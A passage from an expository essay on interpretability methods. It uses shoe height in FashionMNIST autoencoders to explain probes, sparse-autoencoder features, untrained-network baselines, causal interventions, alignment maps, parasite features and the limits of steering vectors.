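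Training on fewer labelled examples also limits the probe, since a general rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary facts. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training data, probes for parts of speech became more selective with little loss of accuracy, but probes for sentence structure got much worse. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies the same idea by scoring a probe on the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states. Fewer bits are needed if the probe can learn the rule from a few examples.

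A yes/no concept may need very few labels, as the title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests. One of the probes the paper evaluates compares a new state with the average positive and average negative examples. The number of labels matters more when one compares probes on inputs of different lengths. A linear probe for height must fit 21 constants on a 20-number code and 785 on the pixels. With 50 labelled shoes, the probe on the code would probably be more accurate for reasons unrelated to what the encoder has learned.

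### A protocol for shoe height

The numbers in this protocol are proposals, not results.

1. Take the sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in FashionMNIST, 21,000 pictures in all. Keep the dataset's test pictures apart, and drop any that are nearly identical to a training picture.
2. Measure each shoe's height. Count the pixel rows from the highest to the lowest one that contains a pixel brighter than 50 out of 255, including any empty rows between the straps of a sandal. Repeat with cut-offs of 25 and 100. A dim shoe loses its faint outer rows at a high cut-off, which builds brightness into the labels.
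3. Record each picture's code. For a VAE, record both the means and the noisy codes, and treat the noisy ones as the main test.
4. Fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and choose the penalty by cross-validation on the training pictures. Then fit a small network with one hidden layer of 10 units.
5. Report R² and the average error in rows, for all the shoes and for each category. If sneakers are all about the same height, their R² can be low even when the errors are tiny.
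6. Run the baselines below on the same pictures, with 50, 500, 5,000 and all of the training labels.
7. Repeat everything with five trained encoders and five untrained ones.

| Baseline | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle heights among shoes of the same category | The probe reads only the category |
| Give each cluster of similar shoes one random height | The probe memorises |
| Same encoder with random weights | The architecture and the pictures suffice without training |
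| Ridge regression on the 784 pixels | Height was just as easy to read before encoding |
| Ridge regression on the 20 strongest linear patterns in the pixels | Any compression to 20 numbers would have kept height |
| Ridge regression on average brightness and number of bright pixels | The probe reads brightness or area |

Even a probe that beats the last baseline might use brightness along with other cues. The ideal test would use pairs of shoes that differ only in height or only in brightness, but such pairs are hard to find. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) looked for contrasting pictures among real ones to describe concepts in image models, and the closest matches worked worse than random pictures. They also generated artificial pairs meant to differ in one concept. These improved the descriptions for faces (an F1 of 67% against 66%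 with random pictures) but made them worse for tissue slides (61% against 68%) and satellite images (65% against 70%). They think this is because glasses and hats are local additions, whereas a picture of open water has no clear counterpart.

Shoe height is more like the hat example. One can test the probe by editing pictures: its answer should stay the same when one dims a picture by 30%, and rise by two when one lengthens the shaft of a boot by two rows. The encoder has never seen edited pictures, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

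I would count the result in favour of height if R² on the noisy codes is at least 0.9, the average error is under one row, the trained encoders clearly beat the untrained ones and the shuffled heights in every category, and dimming barely changes the predictions. A tie with the untrained encoders would count against the claim that training contributed to the result. A success that disappears within categories would count against height, since the probe would then be reading the type of shoe. If only the small network succeeds, the code contains height but not in a linear form. If both probes fail with all the labels, the code probably doesn't contain height in any simple form, though a failed probe can't rule out a more complicated one. Failing to beat the pixels shouldn't count against height, because a linear function of these pixels may already predict it closely. Even a full success wouldn't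 show whether the decoder uses the information, and testing that requires an intervention.

### Concepts as sets of data points

The protocol treats height as a number, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat a concept such as "tall shoe" as a set of data points. They define a unit as one or more features of a sparse autoencoder, and compare the concept's set with the set of inputs on which all the unit's features are active. The unit has learned the concept to the extent that the two sets match, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of match.

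Detection requires the unit to be active on every member of the concept, apart from exceptions with zero probability. Separation also requires it to be inactive on every other point in the data. Approximation applies the same two conditions to the whole space, including states that no input in the data produces, and allows a total error of up to ε.

Suppose a state is a single number, the shoe's height, and the data contain low shoes at 8, 9 and 10 and tall ones at 18, 19 and 20. A feature that is active above 5 detects "tall" but doesn't separate it, because the low shoes activate it too. A feature that is active above 14 does both. To test approximation, we can give each whole number from 1 to 28 equal probability. The above-14 feature is active on 14 of these numbers, but only 3 belong to the concept, so the error is 11/28, about 0.39. Combining it with a feature that is active below 21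 leaves the values from 15 to 20 and cuts the error to 3/28, about 0.11. The combination passes the test if ε is 0.15 but fails if ε is 0.05.

Detection is a weak condition, since a feature that is always active detects everything. Separation by one feature is much more demanding. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can. A linear probe could then classify the data perfectly too. Unlike a probe, which fits its boundary to the labels, a sparse autoencoder places its boundaries wherever they help to reconstruct states.

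Several features together can separate concepts that a single feature cannot. For example, separating the medium shoes, at 13 and 14, from the low and tall ones takes two features, one for each side. But no number of features combined in this way can separate "unusually low or tall", because each feature covers a half-line, and any overlap of half-lines that contains 8 and 20 also contains 13. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite unit can separate a concept only if no other data point lies in the region spanned by the concept's members, or arbitrarily close to it.

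These theorems cover only which features could exist. To see which ones training finds, Zhang and colleagues made eight separate clusters of points in two dimensions, treated each as a concept, and trained sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as dimensions. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature in one standard autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.41, and seven features together reached 0.89. In the variant that keeps only the k largest values, the best single feature scored 0.44 and three together scored 0.96. A cluster on the outside needs only one boundary, and in some autoencoders a single feature identified it perfectly. In another, where about nine features were active per input, the best single feature scored only 0.48, and it took three to reach 0.996. So a concept may need several features because of its shape or because training placed the boundaries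 badly. The scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they are closer to the best achievable results than to typical ones.

Sparsity had a large effect on how well the features separated concepts. For each cluster in a second set, some of which overlapped, Zhang and colleagues found the features that were active on every point and checked what else fell in the region where all of those features were active. With about 2 active features per input, 59% of concepts in the standard autoencoders and 76% in the k-largest variant had exactly the same region as another concept. With about 64 active features, around three quarters of the regions contained no other whole concept.

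They studied the effect of dictionary size more fully on photographs and restaurant-style reviews. Among standard autoencoders with similar sparsity, wider ones tended to need fewer features per concept (rank correlations of −0.68 for photographs and −0.40 for reviews). In the k-largest variant, the number of features needed depended on sparsity and hardly on width. A wider dictionary has more boundaries to choose from, but they help only if the right ones are active together.

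The set view also shows that ordinary held-out tests can overstate how well a rule matches a concept. Zhang and colleagues looked for features matching concepts such as "starts with b" and "starts with s" in 36 sparse autoencoders trained on a language model. Only 5% of the letters had a close match. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept more like "b near the start". A rule for this letter scored 0.93 on held-out examples but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A test set for tall shoes should therefore include many near misses, such as thick-soled sandals.

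### Probes against sparse-autoencoder features

If labels are available, an ordinary probe usually reads a concept better than sparse-autoencoder features do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no tasks for language models. They tested whether adding probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to five ordinary kinds of probe would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its score on test data. They chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone.

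Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain from using sparse-autoencoder features with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, although they had expected the features to help most when data were poor. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance in language, sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. One probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms improved the probe's AUC by 0.024.

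The gap between linear probes and sparse autoencoders also appears in artificial data, so messy language data alone don't explain it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial states whose true features are known, and linear probes reach an average F1 of 0.97 on them, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The gap also appears outside language. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports that in a model of protein structure, a probe for helices had an F1 of 0.85, and the best single sparse autoencoder feature had 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. But a probe that read all the features at once recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score, so the sparse autoencoder had kept the concepts but spread them over many features.

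I see little reason to start with a sparse autoencoder for shoe height, since a few lines of code can label every picture. An autoencoder's features may be more useful when nobody has labels or knows which concept to look for. A companion study of the protein model found features for functional patterns that the standard annotations lacked.

### Meaningful-looking features in untrained networks

A feature found without labels needs its own baselines, because it can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with a common automatic method, in which a language model describes a feature from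 inputs that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other inputs activate it. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for larger models. The score fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the trained model's input with fresh noise for every word, so it seems to measure structure in the text that even a random network preserves.

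The features of the random and trained models differed in a way that the usual scores do not capture. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few particular words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, the decoder's vectors had to stay close to their random starting values. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. This version was only partly random, since up to 36% of a vector's squared length could lie in learned directions. But even with the decoder's vectors fixed at their random starting values, the best single feature for a concept predicted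 it with 70% accuracy in one comparison, the same as in the fully trained version.

Four designs were tested on artificial states built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the states, but one recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues think that features succeed at predicting concepts partly because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Someone who searches 4,000 features for the one that best tracks shoe height should therefore choose it on one set of shoes and score it on another, then repeat the whole search on an untrained encoder.

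## How can one test whether the network uses the concept?

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. As an extreme example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine, in *Parasite Features*, adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron outputs −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no outgoing connections. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron doesn't change what the model writes.

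Less extreme cases seem to be common. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) scored sets of sparse-autoencoder features on how well they matched a language model's activations, and separately on how much the model's output changed without them. A good match raised the chance of a large effect by only 8%, from roughly 50% to 54%, possibly because the model can produce the same output in other ways.

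Researchers can test whether the network uses the concept by changing its internal state and observing the output, as Baker and colleagues' Level 3 requires. This is easy to do in an autoencoder, because the decoder is the only part that uses the code. A researcher encodes a shoe, changes the code, decodes both the original and changed codes, and compares the two pictures. If the decoder uses height, the right change to the code should alter only the height of the rebuilt shoe.

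Making a boot taller adds bright pixels, so the total brightness of the picture can't stay the same when the height changes. It is better to hold constant the average brightness inside the shoe, its length, and the shapes of the toe and sole.

### Three ways to change a state

The first intervention erases the concept by removing the part of the state from which a probe reads it. Take the two-dimensional code from earlier, but let 2z₁ + z₂ + 10 now be the height at which the decoder draws the shoe. The readout vector is r = (2, 1). To erase height from a state z, we subtract the part of z that lies along r:

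z′ = z − (z·r / r·r) r

For the state (1, 3), z·r and r·r are both 5, so the new state is (−1, 2) and the decoder draws the shoe 10 pixels tall instead of 15. It now draws every shoe 10 pixels tall, but differences at right angles to r remain. If the decoder ignored the part of the code along r, the pictures wouldn't change.

Removing anything from a state may damage the output, so the researcher should also erase random directions for comparison. If erasing the height doesn't change the output, the network may still use the height, because the code may hold a second copy that the probe didn't find. Sutter and colleagues also note that language models can compensate for missing components.

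The second intervention pushes the state along a direction v by adding λv, where λ sets the strength. In language models, v is called a steering vector. A common method, contrastive activation addition, computes v by taking the average state on inputs that show some behaviour and subtracting the average state on inputs that don't. For shoes, v would be the average code of tall shoes minus the average code of low ones. Unlike erasure, pushing tests whether the output changes gradually. But this v also contains whatever else distinguishes tall shoes from low ones, and a large λ can produce states unlike any in the decoder's training.

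The third is the interchange intervention, which swaps in the part of the state that another input would have produced. The input under study is the base, and the other input is the source. With z_b and z_s as their codes, the swap for height is

z′ = z_b + ((z_s − z_b)·r / r·r) r

Let the base be (1, 3), a shoe 15 pixels tall, and the source (4, 1), a shoe 19 pixels tall. The source minus the base is (3, −2), whose dot product with r is 4, so the swap adds 0.8 × (2, 1). The result is (2.6, 3.8), and the decoder draws a shoe 19 pixels tall. An interchange doesn't require choosing a strength, and it gives an exact prediction, that the decoder will draw the base shoe at the source's height. It tests whether this part of the code is enough to control the height, whereas erasure tests whether the decoder needs it.

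### Testing a whole algorithm

Interchange interventions can also test whether a network works through the same steps as an algorithm that a person has written down. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a foundation for much of the research on networks' inner workings. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny example. The algorithm copies its first input into a variable V₁ and its second into V₂, then answers "true" if both are true. The network receives x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden neurons:

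h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

We can test whether h₁ plays the role of V₁ using the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping V₁ in the algorithm changes the answer from false to true. Swapping h₁ in the network sets it to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network's answer stays false and doesn't match the algorithm's.

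Each neuron mixes the two inputs, but rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees undoes the mixing and gives new coordinates y₁ and y₂ that equal x₁ and x₂. If we swap y₁ and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites the network's states as the algorithm's variables. To make a swap, one applies φ to both states, copies the chosen variable from the source to the base, applies the reverse function φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the network's answer then matches the algorithm's. For V₁, the network matches on 15 of the 16 pairs (94%) without the rotation and on all 16 with it. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always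 answered "false" would match on 12 pairs (75%).

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, learns one. It keeps the network's weights fixed, makes many swaps, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Earlier methods searched through groups of neurons, which would fail in the example above because neither neuron belongs to a single variable.

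They tested the method on a puzzle with four objects, where the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair both match or neither does. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. For an algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, the search found subspaces in the first layer of a trained network with 100% accuracy. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the grouping of neurons closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%. For another algorithm that also solves the puzzle, but stores the first object, the search stayed near 50%, so the test could reject a wrong hypothesis.

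A perfect score can mislead about what a subspace contains. In a language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into parts representing each word's identity. The model seemed to be storing the two words' identities rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that passes the test for shoe height might hold the positions of the shoe's top and sole.

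They also ran the search on untrained networks, which solve the puzzle only by chance. The search found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose above chance in very wide ones because the search had many more random mechanisms to choose from. This was an early sign that a powerful search could find an algorithm in a network that had never learned it.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

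Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem that came up earlier: if the alignment map may be any reversible function, every network implements every algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences and digital pictures do.
- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same state.
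- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer some state of that layer leads to it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A second algorithm for the "and" network shows why the theorem holds. It first computes a variable V that is 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, then answers "true" if V and x₁ are both 1. This computes "and" correctly, but in a roundabout way. The network only adds its inputs with weights, and neither neuron compares them.

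An alignment map can supply the comparison. Each of the four inputs produces its own state, so the map can label each state with the pair (V, x₁):

| Input | Label (V, x₁) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | False |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | False |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | False |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | True |

Swapping V turns one label into another, and the reverse map returns the state that belongs to the new label. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the label (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), which belongs to the state for the input (1, 1). The network therefore outputs "true", as the algorithm does. All 16 swaps match, but the comparison takes place in the map, not in the network.

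The general proof works the same way. Injectivity means the map can recover the input from the state, and then compute the value of any variable the algorithm might use. The same assumption gave a lossless encoder an identifier for every property of its pictures. Surjectivity guarantees that some state produces any answer a swap requires, so the map can always supply one.

No linear map could do this for V. In this network, a linear swap makes the final sum h₁ + h₂ a linear function of the source's two inputs, plus a constant. With (1, 0) as the base, the sum would have to be above 1.8 for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not for (0, 1) and (1, 0). That is impossible, because such a function has the same total over the first pair as over the second.

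Surjectivity gives an autoencoder some protection. For example, the earlier decoder draws every shoe 12 pixels tall. No state produces an 18-pixel shoe, so no alignment map, however complicated, can make the decoder appear to use height. The risk of a false match is greater for a decoder that can draw shoes of all heights, because a flexible map could link those heights to a variable the decoder doesn't use.

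Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with reversible neural networks of various sizes. On the four-object puzzle, the most complex of these maps reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks. The team also used indirect object identification, a language task in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised language models. These untrained networks couldn't do either task, which put them outside the theorem's assumptions, so the problem evidently extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

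Training did affect how simple the map could be. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear maps were tracking what the model had learned, but say they can't justify this formally.

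They advise deciding case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that a network stores the concept linearly may restrict the map to linear functions. Without such a reason, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

### Can simplicity or generalisation rescue the test?

In the 2025 paper with Harding, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are also willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm if a map gives complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People want explanations that predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child solves a same-or-different puzzle with shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to solve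 it with arrows. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions.

The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues offer some support for this reply. Maps trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. For shoes, one could fit the map on sneakers and boots and test it on sandals.

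Other restrictions help. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each of the algorithm's variables a separate part of the network, penalising maps that assume away a causal influence, and changing several variables at once. It calls these measures partial because a consistency score can't establish that an algorithm is a good explanation.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't settle the matter either, as the neuron for gender shows. Let the model's state be (g, n), where g is the output of the useless neuron and the model writes a plural verb if n is above 0. The subject is "the man", so the state is (−1, −1) and the verb is singular. Now use the linear map

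φ(g, n) = (g, n − 2g)

which turns the state into (−1, 1). If we swap in the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman, we get (1, 1), and the reverse map returns the state (1, 3). The verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the original model has no such rule.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map reads a difference along one direction and writes it along another that the network doesn't connect with the first. They prove that invertible linear maps can do this whenever the two directions exist and separate the states well enough, and that rotations can under stricter conditions. They also produced the gender effect in a real language model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions.

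Their more worrying example is one a researcher might believe. When adding 27 and 64, a person gets 11 from the ones digits and carries a one to the tens. Rotations had failed to find a variable for this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that is over 99% accurate on such sums. The slightly richer map succeeded, and swapping in "no carry" from another sum could turn 91 into 81. But the direction that separated states with a carry from states without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answers. The two directions could be lined up in a genuine case, the agreement in number between subject and verb.

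With the two-dimensional subspace erased, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% with random subspaces erased. The subspace was enough to control the answer, but the model hardly needed it for addition. Other components may partly compensate for the erasure, and the model may also store the carry in a nonlinear form.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also looked for a carry in four-digit sums, using a form of distributed alignment search that learns the size of the subspace as well. On new problems, the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. A failure like this is easier to interpret than a success with a more flexible map.

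### When pushing along a direction fails

Steering along a single vector can fail even when the network uses the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-option questions about a language model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly.

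Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction on six models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of a line, namely how much the model's preference for the target answer rises per unit of λ. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of positive states + total variance of negative states)

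where μ is the difference between the two averages, and so also the steering vector. If the average codes of tall and low shoes are 3 units apart and the total variances are 4 and 5, the ratio is 9/9 = 1. If the averages are only 1.5 units apart, it is 0.25. Across all models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and 0.74 after they controlled for differences between layers or between datasets.

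To find out why, they made artificial states with a known true direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the computed vector lined up with that direction (rank correlation 0.91), and only weakly with how many other features were active (−0.33). So steering may often fail because noisy examples give a poor estimate of the direction, though this evidence is only correlational. The tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may not predict whether steering damages ordinary writing.

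Steering may also fail because of where or how the network stores the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best layer depends heavily on the concept, so a study that uses one layer for all concepts can miss a strong effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used two scores to predict the outcome for 24 pairs of opposed concepts. If even a nonlinear readout fails, the concept isn't yet available at that layer and no steering will work there. If only the nonlinear readout succeeds, the concept is present but the difference between averages is the wrong vector. If a linear readout also succeeds, steering works.

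Sometimes the states for successive values of a concept lie on a curve. Pushing the state in a straight line then takes it across the inside of the curve, through states that no input produces. *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026), a set of slides from IPMU, a research institute in Japan, summarises experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues in which straight pushes made the output jump between values that weren't neighbours. Pushes along the curve moved the output smoothly through the values in between. If shoe heights lay on such a curve, a straight push from low to tall might make the output skip the medium heights.

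The result also depends on the strength of the push, λ. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), several studies report that a fixed λ can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a push may damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and that a strength that looks safe on the data used to choose it may not be safe on other data. A researcher should therefore report both the effect on height and the side effects over a range of strengths.

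A successful push doesn't show that the concept has only one direction. Braun compared seven ways of wording the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Height in the two-dimensional code also had many possible directions. A vector may also change a second concept, as happened with shoe height in 2022.

### Which tests together justify the claim?

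A reasonable standard for claiming that a decoder uses height combines a probe with erasure and interchange. First, the probe should pass the earlier tests on new shoes. Second, erasing the directions the probe uses should make the decoder draw the shoes in each category at nearly the same height, while erasing the same number of random directions should not. Third, replacing the base shoe's values along the probe's directions with the source shoe's values should give the base shoe the source's height, to within about a pixel, without changing its toe, sole or average brightness.

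The probe, the erasure and the swap should all use the same part of the code. This guards against parasite features, because the researcher can't read height in one place and write it in another. The map should be the simplest one that works, and the researcher should test it on a category of shoe that wasn't used to fit it. The same procedure should fail on an untrained autoencoder.

| Probe reads height | Erasing it removes height from the picture | Swapping transfers height and little else | Reasonable conclusion |
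|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, also for a new category | The decoder uses height |
| Yes | Yes | No, other properties change too | The decoder uses this part of the code, perhaps for the type of shoe |
| Yes | No | No | The code contains height, but the decoder probably doesn't use this copy |
| Yes | No | Yes | Suspect a parasite feature or a second copy of height |
| Only with a complex probe | Not tested | Only with a complex map | No good evidence of use |

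Steering is useful because it shows whether height changes smoothly, but it shouldn't be required. Failed steering counts against the claim only if the researcher has tried several strengths and has good reason to think the direction is right. If the probe and the swap both succeed but erasure has only a small effect, it is safest to claim only that this part of the code can control height, not that the decoder normally relies on it.

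## How was shoe height found in two autoencoders, and why did brightness come with it?

*Translating between Latent Spaces* came out of a short research sprint in 2022 under John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment. It describes a search for a direction in latent space along which a shoe gets taller. The group found one in each of two VAEs, but moving along the one in the larger VAE also made the shoe brighter.

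### The experiment

Both VAEs had 20 latent dimensions. After training, the smaller one usually used 5 of them and sometimes 6, while the larger usually used 10 and sometimes 9. Giving the models more dimensions made little difference to these numbers.

The group took a shoe from FashionMNIST and rounded every pixel to black or white. They then made a copy and added two white pixels on top, which they treated as two extra pixels of height. Ordinary shoes also differ in texture and shade, and the group hoped that these two flat white shapes would differ in height alone. They encoded both pictures and subtracted one code from the other:

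v_h = e(taller shoe) − e(original shoe)

where e is the encoder. They scaled this vector to length 1 and decoded a series of points on the line that runs through the original shoe's code in that direction.

In the smaller VAE, the decoded shoe grew taller along the line. The group then started from the code of an ordinary shoe, with its greys left in, and moved along the same vector. The height changed again, but only roughly. They had expected this because a VAE's decoder isn't linear. They also warned that moving far enough in any direction leads to codes that decode to images no person would recognise.

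Repeating the procedure with the larger VAE's own encoder gave a new height direction. Moving along it made the shoe brighter as well as taller. Both series of pictures show this, the second more clearly.

To separate the two concepts, they found a vector for brightness and applied Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes one vector perpendicular to another by subtracting the part of the first that lies along the second. They tried this briefly and reported that it didn't work. The brightness vector depended on how they brightened the picture, and it wasn't always perpendicular to the height vector. Moving along the brightness vector also made the shoe taller.

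This is thin evidence. The group judged the results by eye, without measuring height or brightness in the decoded pictures or trying random directions for comparison. Each height direction came from a single pair of pictures, so it includes any other difference between the two encodings. The group made the same edit to the pixels for both VAEs and encoded the result with each model separately, which doesn't require any correspondence between the latent spaces. So despite the write-up's title, they didn't carry a direction or an identifier from one VAE to the other. They did describe a way to transfer an identifier, but worked it through only for their toy world of ten cells.

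The edit probably didn't cause the extra brightness. Every pixel of the shoe was white before and after, so the average brightness inside the shoe stayed the same. If a VAE reconstructed both pictures perfectly, adding the difference between their codes to the first code would turn the first picture into the second. Any extra brightness must have come from imperfect reconstruction, from moving the code further than that difference, or from applying the vector to a different shoe. We can't tell how much each contributed without measuring.

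### Why a right angle did not help

An illustration with invented numbers shows how Gram-Schmidt can fail. Suppose that a code has two numbers, and that the readout vectors are (1, 0) for height and (1, 1) for brightness. Making the shoe taller in the picture moves its code by (1, 0), and brightening it moves the code by (0, 1). The dot product of a move with each readout vector gives the effects:

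| Move | Change in height | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the height edit | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the brightness edit | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), the height edit minus the brightness edit | 1 | 0 |

The height edit brightens the shoe, as it did in the larger VAE. Gram-Schmidt takes the height edit v_h and subtracts the part that lies along the brightness edit v_b:

v_h − (v_h·v_b / v_b·v_b) v_b

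The two edits are perpendicular, so v_h·v_b is 0 and the procedure returns (1, 0) unchanged, which still makes the shoe brighter. Subtracting the whole brightness edit, as in the last row, changes only the height, although the resulting move is not perpendicular to either edit.

A move doesn't change brightness if its dot product with the brightness readout vector is zero. Its angle with another move that brightens the shoe doesn't matter. Gram-Schmidt works in the example if we give it the readout vector (1, 1) instead of the brightness edit. It then subtracts (½, ½) from (1, 0) and returns (½, −½), which adds half a unit of height and no brightness. In a real VAE, one could estimate the readout vectors by varying each used dimension slightly and measuring how the decoded picture changes.

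A commenter on the write-up suggested adjusting α by hand in the mixture v_b + αv_h until the brightness stops changing, which requires no readout vectors. In the illustration, the mixture is (α, 1), which changes brightness by α + 1, so the search should end at α = −1. The result, (−1, 1), makes the shoe shorter at constant brightness and is the reverse of the (1, −1) in the table.

The commenter also asked whether the group had run into a collinearity problem, and there is a case in which no mixture works. Let the height edit change height by a and brightness by b, and let the brightness edit change height by c and brightness by d. If d isn't zero, the mixture v_h − (b/d)v_b leaves brightness alone and changes height by

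a − bc/d

This is zero when ad = bc, meaning the two edits have proportional effects. For example, if one edit adds 2 units of height and 1 of brightness, and the other adds 4 and 2, any mixture that cancels the brightness also cancels the height.

Cancelling the brightness change is also difficult when the two edits have nearly proportional effects on height and brightness. In the larger VAE, the brightness direction also made the shoe taller. Suppose the height edit adds 1 unit of height and 1 of brightness, and the brightness edit adds 2 of height and 3 of brightness. Subtracting a third of the brightness edit from the height edit cancels the brightness change but leaves only a third of a unit of height. Gaining a whole unit requires moving three times as far, perhaps into a region where the readout vectors are different.

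Even if the two edits have exactly proportional effects, another move may still separate height from brightness, because the edits span at most two dimensions and the larger VAE used about ten. Changing height alone is impossible only if the readout vectors for height and brightness are parallel at that point.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

Multiplying each code by an invertible matrix M after the encoder puts it in new coordinates. Multiplying the result by the inverse M⁻¹ just before the decoder restores the original numbers, so the decoder produces the same pictures as before.

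In the new coordinates a move v becomes Mv. The readout vector r has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀr, because the same change to the picture must still count as the same change in height. Their product is

((M⁻¹)ᵀr)·(Mv) = rᵀM⁻¹Mv = r·v

so it doesn't depend on the coordinates. The dot product of two moves v and w, however, becomes

(Mv)·(Mw) = vᵀMᵀMw

and all angles between moves stay the same only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity. In other words, M may rotate or reflect the space and stretch it equally in every direction, but nothing else. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, make the same point about the inner layers of language and vision models. They conclude that only the products of readout vectors and moves are intrinsic to a model.

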